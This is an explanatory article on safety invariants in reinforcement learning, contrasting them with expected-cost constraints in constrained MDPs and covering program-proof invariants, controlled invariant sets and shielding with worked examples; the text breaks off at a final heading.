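# Safety invariants in reinforcement learning, and how they differ from the constraints of constrained Markov decision processes

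## Decision processes, trajectories and costs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers usually care about more than reward. A walking robot should not fall over, a self-driving car should not hit a pedestrian, and a treatment policy should not push a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that expresses such requirements as mathematical conditions on the agent's behaviour.

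A safety invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the agent can reach. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead limits an expected total cost, so it permits some violations as long as the average stays within the limit.

A constraint can reasonably apply at every step or only on average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the torque limit on a robot's joints as an example of a strict requirement, because exceeding it even once can do irreversible damage. For a network operator who wants few lost data packets, a limit on the average is enough, because one lost packet hardly matters and customers notice the average. A third family of conditions lies between these and limits the total cost or the probability of violation in individual runs.

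### States, actions and transition probabilities

All of these conditions rest on the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the 1950s. Operations researchers used it for problems such as inventory control long before machine learning researchers did. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities and a reward function.

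A state describes the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. For example, a car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because both affect where it goes next. An action is something the agent can choose to do in a state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for that step. At the next time step, the agent chooses again. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

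Take a small example. An agent at Start can go along a ledge, which pays more, or by the road, which pays less.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ledge | 10 | Goal with probability 0.98, Ice with probability 0.02 | 0 |
| Start | Road | 6 | Goal for certain | 0 |
| Ice | any | 0 | Pit for certain | 1, for entering Pit |
| Goal | none | 0 | final state | 0 |
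| Pit | none | 0 | final state, and the only unsafe one | 0 |

Start, Ice, Goal and Pit are states, and Ledge and Road are actions. The unsafe set, the states the agent must never enter, contains only Pit. The other three states form the safe set. The formal model has no last time step, so a final state leads back to itself forever, with no further reward or cost.

Much of the standard theory excludes states like Pit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms rely on ergodicity, the assumption that suitable behaviour can eventually take the agent from any state to any other. This assumption fails wherever an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. A reinforcement-learning agent also normally starts without the transition probabilities listed in the table and has only its own experience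 to learn from.

### Policies and trajectories

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each available action and draws one. For example, an agent might toss a coin at Start and take the Ledge on heads. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and treats that state the same way whenever it recurs. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions.

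Feinberg and Shwartz find no general agreement on whether "stationary" excludes randomisation. They record "deterministic" as a name for policies that are both stationary and nonrandomised. By contrast, McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lets a deterministic policy depend on the whole history. It is safest to treat randomisation and memory as separate properties, and to use "deterministic" only to mean that a policy does not randomise.

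An ordinary MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state (*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020), so the agent does not need memory. With constraints, it may. Suppose an agent may never accumulate more than three units of cost in a run. Whether it can take another one-unit action depends on the cost it has already accumulated, which the current state may not show. According to *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the usual Markovian and history-dependent policies are rarely feasible when a budget must hold at every moment, and the agent has to track past costs too. When costs are random, a record of states and actions does not reveal their sum. A common remedy is state augmentation, which adds the running total to the state.

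A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on from one run of the agent in its environment. The example has three possible trajectories. The agent can take the Road and reach Goal, take the Ledge and reach Goal, or take the Ledge, land on Ice and end in Pit. The agent chooses a policy rather than a trajectory, and the policy, the start state and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each trajectory is. If the agent always takes the Ledge, the Road trajectory has probability 0, the Ledge trajectory that reaches Goal has probability 0.98, and the one that ends in Pit has probability 0.02. Every requirement on a policy, strict or lenient, is a requirement on the probability distribution over trajectories.

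### Totals, averages and "almost surely"

The ordinary aim in reinforcement learning is to maximise expected total reward. The expectation is the average over all trajectories, with each one weighted by its probability. The total needs some care, because a process that runs for ever can pile up an infinite sum. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward t steps away by γ^t. For a policy π the quantity to maximise is then

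J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. The example reaches a final state after at most two steps, so discounting is unnecessary (γ = 1).

Along with the reward, the environment returns a second number, the cost, which the agent should keep low. The cost may measure damage, or it may be 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, as in the table. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead, but would have to decide in advance how much to subtract for each fall into Pit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* contrasts separate costs with Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which on one reading holds that a single reward function is enough for any problem we might want an intelligent agent to solve. The post argues that most problems are easier to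 specify with several objectives. In the example, an agent that considers only reward takes the Ledge, because ten is more than six and the rewards don't account for the fall.

Discounting costs makes a late harm count for less than an early one, even if the injury is the same. At γ = 0.99, a fall 100 steps into the run counts roughly a third as much as a fall at the start.

For the agent that always takes the Ledge, the expected total cost without discounting is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. No trajectory has that cost, because each costs either 0 or 1, and on average one run in fifty costs 1. The probability of entering Pit at least once grows with repeated use, reaching 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, over 100 independent runs.

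In the example, a trajectory enters Pit at most once, at a cost of 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of ever entering Pit. The two can differ when an agent can stay in the unsafe set for more than one step. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps there at a cost of 1 per step, and the other runs spend none, the expected cost is 0.5 but the probability of a violation is 0.01. Researchers are still studying how a limit on expected cost relates to a limit on the probability of violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost function for which limiting cumulative cost is sufficient to limit the probability of violation, but notes that the two formulations are not equivalent.

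"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is slightly weaker than "in every conceivable case". If someone tosses a fair coin forever, tails almost surely comes up at least once, although an endless run of heads is a possible sequence with probability zero. For finite models and runs of finite length, an event happens almost surely exactly when it happens on every trajectory that has a positive probability. An agent that always takes the Road almost surely incurs no cost. This is not true of an agent that always takes the Ledge, and it would not be true even if the chance of Ice were one in a billion.

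With these terms the choice between "never" and "rarely" fits into a few symbols. Write C for the total cost of a run, d for the cost limit and δ for a tolerated probability. McMahan sets three requirements side by side:

- Expectation constraint: E[C] ≤ d
- Chance constraint: P[C > d] ≤ δ
- Almost-sure constraint: P[C ≤ d] = 1

Expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints all apply to the same total cost C. An expectation constraint averages it over trajectories, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. A chance constraint bounds the probability that a run exceeds the limit, but not by how much. An almost-sure constraint requires runs to stay within the limit with probability one. McMahan also gives an "anytime" version of each, in which the running total must meet the requirement at every step, not only at the end. Wachi and colleagues include the condition closest to a safety invariant,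 which requires the cost of each step, rather than the total, to stay below a threshold with probability one.

### A safe state with no way out

Ice is not in the unsafe set, so an agent that reaches it has incurred no cost and violated nothing. But every action from Ice leads to Pit, so a violation on the next step is certain.

The usual word for such a state is "irrecoverable". Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, apply it to a state outside the unsafe set from which every possible sequence of actions eventually leads into the unsafe set. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to avoid it, even if the driver brakes at once. A second car still has room to slow down, but must do so before its state becomes irrecoverable too. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, give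 an equivalent definition based on viability. A state is viable if some policy that starts there never reaches an unsafe state, and a safe state that is not viable is irrecoverable.

Both definitions assume deterministic transitions, but the Ledge has random ones. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) states the definition for random transitions. Start is not irrecoverable under any of these definitions, because the Road always leads to Goal.

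Papers define "safe" differently. Luo and Ma call every state outside the user's unsafe set safe, including Ice. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) sorts states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe, and calls a state safe only if the agent can always stay out of the unsafe region from there, as with a car a kilometre from the kerb. Thomas and colleagues count irrecoverable states as unsafe. Luo and Ma's definition has the practical advantage that the designer can say which states are safe without knowing how the environment behaves.

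Which states are irrecoverable depends on the environment. In *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the practitioner specifies the unsafe set, and the system's dynamics determine which of the remaining states are irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues likewise do not expect an engineer to list the irrecoverable states. They assume that from any such state a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. For a car, the time it needs to come to a complete stop bounds how far ahead it has to plan. For Ice, the number of steps is one.

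Even so, checking only one step ahead fails in the example. Neither action at Start leads straight to Pit, so a rule against actions that might enter Pit immediately allows the Ledge. On Ice, the same rule forbids every action, but the agent has to take one. The agent can avoid Pit only by its choice at Start. To be certain of avoiding Pit, it has to stay within the states from which it can keep out of Pit for good, and these form a smaller set than the safe set.

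## What a safety invariant is

"Never enter Pit" is a safety invariant, but reinforcement learning has no standard definition of the term. Papers use "state-wise constraint", "hard constraint" or "instantaneous constraint" for nearly the same thing.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) uses all three names. In its state-wise constrained MDP, every transition from s to s′ under action a has one or more costs Cᵢ(s, a, s′), and a policy is feasible only if Cᵢ(s, a, s′) ≤ wᵢ on every transition of its trajectories. With the costs of the ledge example and a limit of w = 0, a feasible policy never enters Pit. One of the paper's examples is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface.

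In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) consider the states from which a given policy stays in the safe set at every step with probability one. They call the policy feasible if at least one such state exists. Read literally, this definition makes "always take the Ledge" feasible, since an agent that has already reached Goal stays safe forever. The same policy does not meet Zhao and colleagues' definition, because one of its trajectories enters Pit. Hao and colleagues have the same aim, since they train from the agent's actual starting states, but the two papers use "feasible" to mean different things.

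Papers also differ on when the constraint applies. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy satisfies it from methods that keep every policy within it during training. If a guarantee covers only the final policy, the agent may still violate the constraint while it is learning.

Computer scientists who prove programs correct had a sharper definition decades earlier, and it carries over to MDPs with little change.

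### Invariants in program proofs

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) begins the history in 1949, when Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions that a checker can verify one at a time and that together imply the whole program is correct. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) turned this into a formal method. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that, for every command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is also true. By induction on the number of commands executed, if a run begins with a true proposition, then the proposition at every connection it passes is true when it gets there.

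Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) replaced flowcharts with axioms and rules of inference for program text. His rule for loops covers programs of the form "while B, do S". Suppose that whenever a condition P and B are both true, running S once leaves P true. Then P is a loop invariant, and if it is true before the loop starts, it is still true when the loop ends, at which point B is false.

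Hoare's own example, which Apt and Olderog work through line by line, divides x by y using only subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The loop invariant is x = r + y·q. For x = 17 and y = 5, the successive values give

17 = 17 + 5·0 = 12 + 5·1 = 7 + 5·2 = 2 + 5·3.

The loop stops at r = 2 because 2 is less than 5. The invariant then guarantees, regardless of how many times the loop ran, that the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2.

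The invariant has to hold only at chosen points of the run. In the middle of a pass, after the program has subtracted 5 from r but before it has added 1 to q, the equation is false. Similarly, an agent's invariant covers only the states at its time steps. A robot whose model has ten steps a second could cross a forbidden line and return between two steps without violating the invariant.

### Safety properties and their bad prefixes

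Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) extended Floyd's method to programs with several processes running at once. Lamport later recalled that few such programs are supposed to stop, so he needed a more general notion of correctness than producing the right final answer. He separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his main example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages n in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b.

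Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated for ever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the ones it allows. In their definition, P is a safety property if every forbidden sequence σ has a finite beginning that already settles the matter:

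σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. The usual name for such a beginning is a bad prefix. Whatever happens after it, the violation stands. "Never enter Pit" fits the definition, because a trajectory that has reached Pit has broken the rule for good. So does "reach Goal within ten steps", since no later event can repair ten steps without Goal. A ceiling of three units on a run's accumulated cost fits too, as long as costs are never negative.

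"Reach Goal eventually" has no bad prefixes, because any finite sequence of states could still be followed by Goal. That makes it a liveness property. Many requirements mix the two types, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep out of Pit until you reach Goal, and do reach it" combines a ban on entering Pit before Goal with a requirement to reach Goal eventually.

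A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, so designers also specify liveness properties, which require the program to make progress. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually serves this purpose.

A property in this sense classifies each trajectory as allowed or forbidden. A limit on expected cost is not such a property, because expected cost is an average over trajectories and can't be determined from a single one.

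### Conditions on states and conditions on histories

An invariant is the simplest type of safety property. In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) define it by a condition Φ on states, and a system satisfies the invariant if and only if Φ is true in every reachable state. In an MDP, the reachable states depend on the policy. A state is reachable under a policy if the agent can get there from the start state by steps that each have positive probability. If the agent always takes the Road, it can reach only Start and Goal, so "not in Pit" is an invariant. If it takes the Ledge, or tosses a coin between Ledge and Road, it can reach all four states, and the invariant fails.

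For a finite system, a computer can check an invariant by visiting every reachable state once. Baier and Katoen use depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and backs up to try the next branch. The running time is proportional to the number of reachable states and transitions. If the search reaches a state where Φ is false, it can return the path to that state as a counterexample. For the Ledge policy, that path is Start, Ice, Pit.

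Every invariant is a safety property, because a trajectory that violates it contains a first state in which Φ is false, and the trajectory up to that state is a bad prefix. Not every safety property is an invariant. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered the correct PIN. The state "paying out" doesn't show whether the customer entered the correct PIN earlier, so no condition on that state alone can express the rule. They also describe a traffic light in which yellow must come immediately before every red phase. Whether red is allowed depends on the previous colour, so a condition on the current colour alone can't express this rule either.

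A monitor closes this gap. This small automaton reads each state as the agent enters it and records only the fact the rule depends on. If a hospital robot must never enter the ward (B) before visiting the disinfection station (A), for example, the monitor needs three states.

| Monitor state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters any other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
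| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The monitor can run alongside the MDP, with the pair (s, m) as the new state, where s is the robot's place and m is the monitor's state. If the environment moves from s to s′ with some probability, the pair moves from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with the same probability, where m′ is the table's entry for m when the robot enters s′. Rewards stay the same. In this enlarged MDP, the trajectory rule becomes the invariant that m is never "violated".

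The enlarged MDP also gives the policy the memory it needs. The corridor outside the ward, which is one state in the original MDP, becomes two states, (corridor, waiting) and (corridor, cleared), and the robot may go through the ward door only from (corridor, cleared). A cost budget needs the same kind of state augmentation, but with the running total of cost in place of the monitor's state.

A monitor enlarges the state space, so an MDP of 1,000 states can grow to as many as 3,000 with a three-state monitor. Ten independent rules, each with a three-state monitor, need up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of monitor states, or about 59 million states in total, although many may be unreachable. Some safety properties have no finite monitor. Baier and Katoen give the example of a drinks machine where the number of coins inserted must always be at least the number of drinks dispensed. A monitor for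 this rule would have to count without limit. No monitor of this type works for a liveness property, because there is no moment at which the monitor could move to "violated".

### True invariants and inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds in the start state and still holds after any permitted step from a state that satisfies it. A checker can test both requirements without following whole trajectories, and Lamport proves his buffer program correct by verifying them. A condition can be true in every reachable state without being inductive, in which case this step-by-step check fails.

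"Not in Pit" is an invariant under the policy that always chooses the Road at Start, since the agent only ever visits Start and Goal. But it is not inductive, because Ice satisfies the condition and the next step from Ice leads to Pit. The agent never gets to Ice, but that is a fact about the whole run, and a check of single steps does not use it. The stronger condition "in neither Pit nor Ice" is inductive, because Start satisfies it, the Road leads to Goal, and Goal leads back to itself. This condition implies "not in Pit", so it proves what the designer wanted.

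The bound on Lamport's buffer has to be strengthened in the same way. The bound 0 ≤ n ≤ b is true in every reachable state. It is also true in a state where the buffer is full and a producer that has already checked for space is about to add its message, but the next step from that state breaks it. The program never reaches that state, but the bound alone does not rule it out. Lamport therefore attaches stronger assertions to the points of the program, including one that implies the buffer has room whenever the producer has passed its check. Every step preserves these assertions, and the bound follows from them.

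Such a strengthening always exists, because the set of reachable states is inductive, but finding one simple enough to check is hard. Apt and Olderog write that discovering the loop invariant in Hoare's division program "is essential for the proof to succeed".

### Controlled invariant sets

An inductive invariant is defined for a fixed program or policy. For example, Hao and colleagues show that when the transitions and the policy are deterministic, the states from which that policy stays safe form a forward-invariant set, meaning that an agent in the set remains in it. A designer of a learning agent has no policy yet and wants to know which actions any safe policy may use. A controlled invariant set doesn't require a fixed policy, only that each state in the set has an action that keeps the agent in the set.

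A set K of safe states is a controlled invariant set if for every state s in K there is an action a with

Σ p(s′ | s, a) = 1, summed over all s′ in K.

In words, every state in K has an action that is certain to keep the agent in K. An agent that starts in K and always picks such an action never leaves, and so never enters the unsafe set. If K₁ and K₂ are controlled invariant sets for the same unsafe set, so is their union, because an action that keeps the agent in K₁ or K₂ also keeps it in the union. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest controlled invariant set.

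In a finite MDP a short algorithm finds it. Start with the safe set, K₀. In each round, keep a state only if it has at least one action that leads back into the current set with probability one:

Kᵢ₊₁ = { s in Kᵢ : for some action a, Σ p(s′ | s, a) = 1 over s′ in Kᵢ }.

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. The remaining set is a fixed point, meaning that the operation leaves it unchanged. It is the greatest fixed point because the procedure starts with every state that could qualify and removes only those that cannot. Every state in a controlled invariant set has an action that leads only to states in that set, so none of them can be the first to be removed. Each round except the last removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of safe states.

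On the ledge example the algorithm takes two rounds.

| Stage | States kept | Actions still permitted at Start | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₀ | Start, Ice, Goal | Ledge, Road | Pit is unsafe |
| K₁ | Start, Goal | Ledge, Road | every action on Ice leads to Pit |
| K₂ = K₁ | Start, Goal | Road | the Ledge can lead to Ice, which is gone |

The remaining set is {Start, Goal}, and the Road is the only permitted action at Start. A shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could break an invariant, can enforce this restriction while the agent learns.

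The algorithm can remove a state even if the agent would probably avoid Pit from there. If the Ledge were the only action at Start, the agent would reach Goal 98 times in 100, so Start would not be irrecoverable in the sense of Thomas and colleagues. The algorithm would still remove Start, because the agent could not be certain of staying out of Pit.

### Why "almost surely" means "no path"

The algorithm checks, one step at a time, whether any successor state with positive probability lies outside the set. This check is meant to ensure that, over an infinite trajectory, the agent almost surely never enters the unsafe set. With countably many states, the one-step and infinite-trajectory conditions are equivalent.

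Suppose first that some finite path from the start state to an unsafe state has positive probability, say one in a billion. Then the probability of a violation is at least that, so it is not almost sure that the agent avoids the unsafe set.

Suppose instead that no such path exists. Every violating trajectory begins with a finite path that ends in its first unsafe state. If there are countably many states, there are countably many finite paths, so the probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of the finite paths that end in their first unsafe state. Each of these probabilities is zero, so the probability of a violation is also zero.

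The proof uses the bad prefix, and the result is false for liveness properties. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, tails almost surely comes up, even though every finite run of heads has positive probability. No finite run of heads violates the property that tails eventually comes up, because the next toss could still be tails.

It also needs the states to be countable. If a robot's next position is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and every position below 0.5 is unsafe, then each exact position has probability zero. No path to an unsafe position has positive probability, yet the robot ends up in the unsafe set half the time. In continuous systems, engineers have to reason about whole regions, for example with barrier functions.

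In the countable case, it matters only whether a probability is zero, so the algorithm returns the same set whether the chance of Ice is 0.02, 0.5 or 10⁻⁹.

### The case for invariants

People who favour invariants want a guarantee about each run. An expected cost of 0.02 can describe a fleet of machines well, but it is an average and does not guarantee that any particular machine is safe for the person standing next to it. Zhao and colleagues argue that many critical constraints in practice must hold at every step, and they give collision avoidance for autonomous cars as an example. Whether a car is about to hit something depends on its present state, and a month without collisions does not offset a collision today.

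Testing can easily miss rare failures. An agent that fails in one run in a million has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 test runs in a row. Lamport had the same worry about programs with several processes, whose steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all. An inductive invariant can be proved by checking individual steps instead of whole trajectories. A system with two possible outcomes at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories, about 10³⁰, but if it has only a few thousand states, a computer can check every transition in moments. The conclusion then covers runs of any length.

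The controlled invariant set also does not depend on the reward, because the fixed-point algorithm does not use it. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty for each fall into Pit has to set the penalty according to the reward. With a reward of 10 for the Ledge and 6 for the Road, the penalty must exceed 200 before the agent prefers the Road, because the fall happens with probability 0.02 and 0.02 × 200 = 4 equals the Ledge's advantage. If someone later raises the Ledge's reward to 1,000, the penalty must exceed 49,700. With the invariant set, a team can change the agent's task without redoing the safety analysis. This is useful in reinforcement learning because designers often adjust the reward many times before the agent does what they want.

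A proof that an invariant holds assumes a correct model of which transitions are possible. If the model is wrong, the invariant can fail in the real environment, and checking the proof would not reveal this.

### When no policy qualifies

Suppose the Road leads to Pit with probability one in a million. The algorithm now strikes out the Road in the first round and the Ledge in the second. Start has no permitted action left and drops out, so no policy from Start satisfies the invariant. The Ledge is 20,000 times as dangerous as the Road, but the invariant rules out both and gives no reason to prefer either. This is a serious defect for someone who has to run a real machine, because nearly everything has some small chance of failing.

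Random noise can make it impossible to stay safe indefinitely. Engineers often model disturbances such as wind or sensor error with a normal distribution, which gives every interval some positive probability, however small. Suppose such noise is added to a robot's position at each step and the safe set is a bounded region. Then, wherever the robot is in the region and whatever it does, it leaves on the next step with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Over an endless run it leaves with probability 1, so the region contains no controlled invariant set.

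Designers usually handle this by assuming that disturbances are bounded. They choose a set W of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as side winds of up to 20 metres per second, and write the next state as f(s, a, w), where w is the disturbance. K is then a controlled invariant set if every state in K has an action a for which f(s, a, w) lies in K for every w in W. In the example, the designer would leave the one-in-a-million failure out of the model, and the Road would again be a controlled invariant set.

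This is reasonable engineering, but it changes the claim from "the robot never leaves the region" to "the robot never leaves the region as long as the wind stays below 20 metres per second". If the wind exceeds that speed with probability at most ε at each step, the chance of this happening at least once in T steps is at most T·ε, which is one in a thousand for ε = 10⁻⁶ and T = 1,000. So the guarantee still depends on how likely the wind is to stay within W, as the designer assumed. Widening W makes that assumption more likely to hold but shrinks K, possibly to the empty set. Because the assumption is explicit, engineers can test it against wind records without knowing anything about the agent.

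Another reply is to measure how far a policy is from satisfying the invariant. In its simplest form, the measure Hao and colleagues use is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. A trajectory without a violation contributes zero. With γ = 0.99, the measure is 0.99 on Ice. At Start it is about 0.0196 for the Ledge and, if the Road fails once in a million runs, about one millionth for the Road. The measure therefore ranks the Road as safer than the Ledge, which the strict invariant could not do. For deterministic transitions and a deterministic policy, Hao and colleagues prove that the measure is zero exactly at the states from which the policy stays safe forever. But their algorithm uses a smoothed version that is slightly above zero even at safe states, so they accept values under a small positive threshold instead of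 requiring zero. An agent that stays under this threshold has low risk, which is a weaker guarantee than an invariant. Limits on the probability of violation also give a weaker guarantee, but they state the accepted risk explicitly.

### When two invariants conflict

A designer may be able to enforce either of two invariants alone but not both together. Suppose an agent in the state Fork has two actions: left, which always leads to Flood, and right, which always leads to Fire. Flood and Fire are final states. If the only rule is "never enter Flood", the agent goes right, and {Fork, Fire} is a controlled invariant set. If the only rule is "never enter Fire", the agent goes left, and {Fork, Flood} is a controlled invariant set. Under both rules, the agent has no permitted action at Fork. The intersection of the two sets, {Fork}, is not a controlled invariant set because both actions leave it.

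The combined rule is still a valid specification. Alpern and Schneider show that the intersection of two safety properties is a safety property, and a policy that satisfies each of two invariants satisfies both. But the two guarantees here rely on different actions at the same state. If a designer computes a controlled invariant set for each rule separately and then intersects them, the agent may therefore reach a state where no action keeps it in both sets. Lamport dealt with a related difficulty in programs. Showing that each process preserved its own assertions was not enough, because a step of the other process could make them false, so he also checked each process's assertions against the other's steps.

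The remedy is to run the fixed-point algorithm once, with every forbidden state in a single unsafe set. With Flood and Fire both in that set, the algorithm removes Fork in the first round. If the agent starts before Fork and can take another route, the algorithm then forbids the actions that might lead to Fork, so the agent avoids the dilemma. A car that must neither cross the centre line nor hit an obstacle can often satisfy both rules by slowing down in time. If the algorithm removes the start state, no policy satisfies all the rules, and the designer learns this before the agent has moved. The designer must then decide which rule to relax.

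## Enforcing an invariant in a finite model: shields

The fixed-point algorithm needs a finite model of the environment, but an agent's full environment is often too large or too poorly known to model. A shield needs only a coarse model of the features that matter for safety. Engineers compute the shield before training, and the agent learns by trial and error among the actions the shield allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2015 on two-player safety games. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

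### From a written rule to a safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, while the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner must save energy without being given the relation between the heater's consumption and the water level.

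The engineer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A matching formula applies when the valve opens.

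A standard translation turns these formulas into a safety automaton, the same kind of device as the hospital robot's monitor. The automaton records how recently the valve changed and moves to an error state as soon as a step breaks the rule.

The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that specifies which observations can follow which actions. For the tank, it tracks how the water level can change within the flow limits above and leaves out probabilities, rewards and energy use. It must include every transition that can happen in the real tank, and it may include others that never happen.

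Combining the two automata gives a safety game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller then picks an action. The controller loses if the safety automaton ever reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of all states from which the controller can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. This region is the game's largest controlled invariant set. The fixed-point algorithm finds it when modified to consider every outcome the abstraction allows instead of every outcome with positive probability.

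The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening the valve would commit the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, which could bring the level to 100. A check covering only the next second would allow this, because the level could reach at most 96 litres in that time. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

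Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule in every environment that fits the abstraction. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. How much the shield interferes depends on how fine the abstraction is, since a coarser one fits more environments and so makes the shield block more actions.

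### A list of allowed actions or a corrected action

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step. The learner then faces an MDP with fewer actions and never tries a forbidden one.

A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even with a policy that has finished learning, and the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the designer must decide what reward to assign to an action that the shield replaced. The designer can either penalize the action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty tends to make the learner avoid the action but does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid it.

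Suppose the learner at Start proposes the Ledge and the shield substitutes the Road. With the second option, the learner records a reward of 6 for the Ledge, the same as for the Road, so it has no reason to prefer either. This is harmless while the shield is on, but if someone removes it after training, the agent may take the Ledge, and one in fifty such runs ends in Pit. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep a post-posed shield active after training under both options.

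The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and in the same step the learner can update its estimates for all the rejected actions ranked above it.

They argue that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. The learner must be able to observe the shield's state, since the allowed actions may depend on it. The shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, because otherwise the combined process is not a fixed MDP.

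The argument carries over only the guarantees that a learning algorithm already has. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) claims that shields that only reject actions lack convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. It proposes a differentiable shield that turns the network's action probabilities into safer ones, so that training can account for the shield's effect.

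### What the first experiments measured

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. The others included driving a car clockwise around a block and playing *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Outcome with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
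| 9×9 grid | No crashes, and at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations, but only one version found the best path |
| Car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | No violations, similar scores |
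| Water tank | The rule above | Under 1 second | Same optimal policy, reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. A shield's model can be much smaller than the learner's. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only images of the screen, while the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

The absence of violations is weak evidence, at least in the grid worlds, because the abstraction there was an exact model and the proof already ruled violations out. The learning results are more informative, and they depended on the setup. In the 15×9 grid, the learner found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. Some of the gain in learning speed came from the extra updates that each correction allowed.

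### Shields that tolerate some risk

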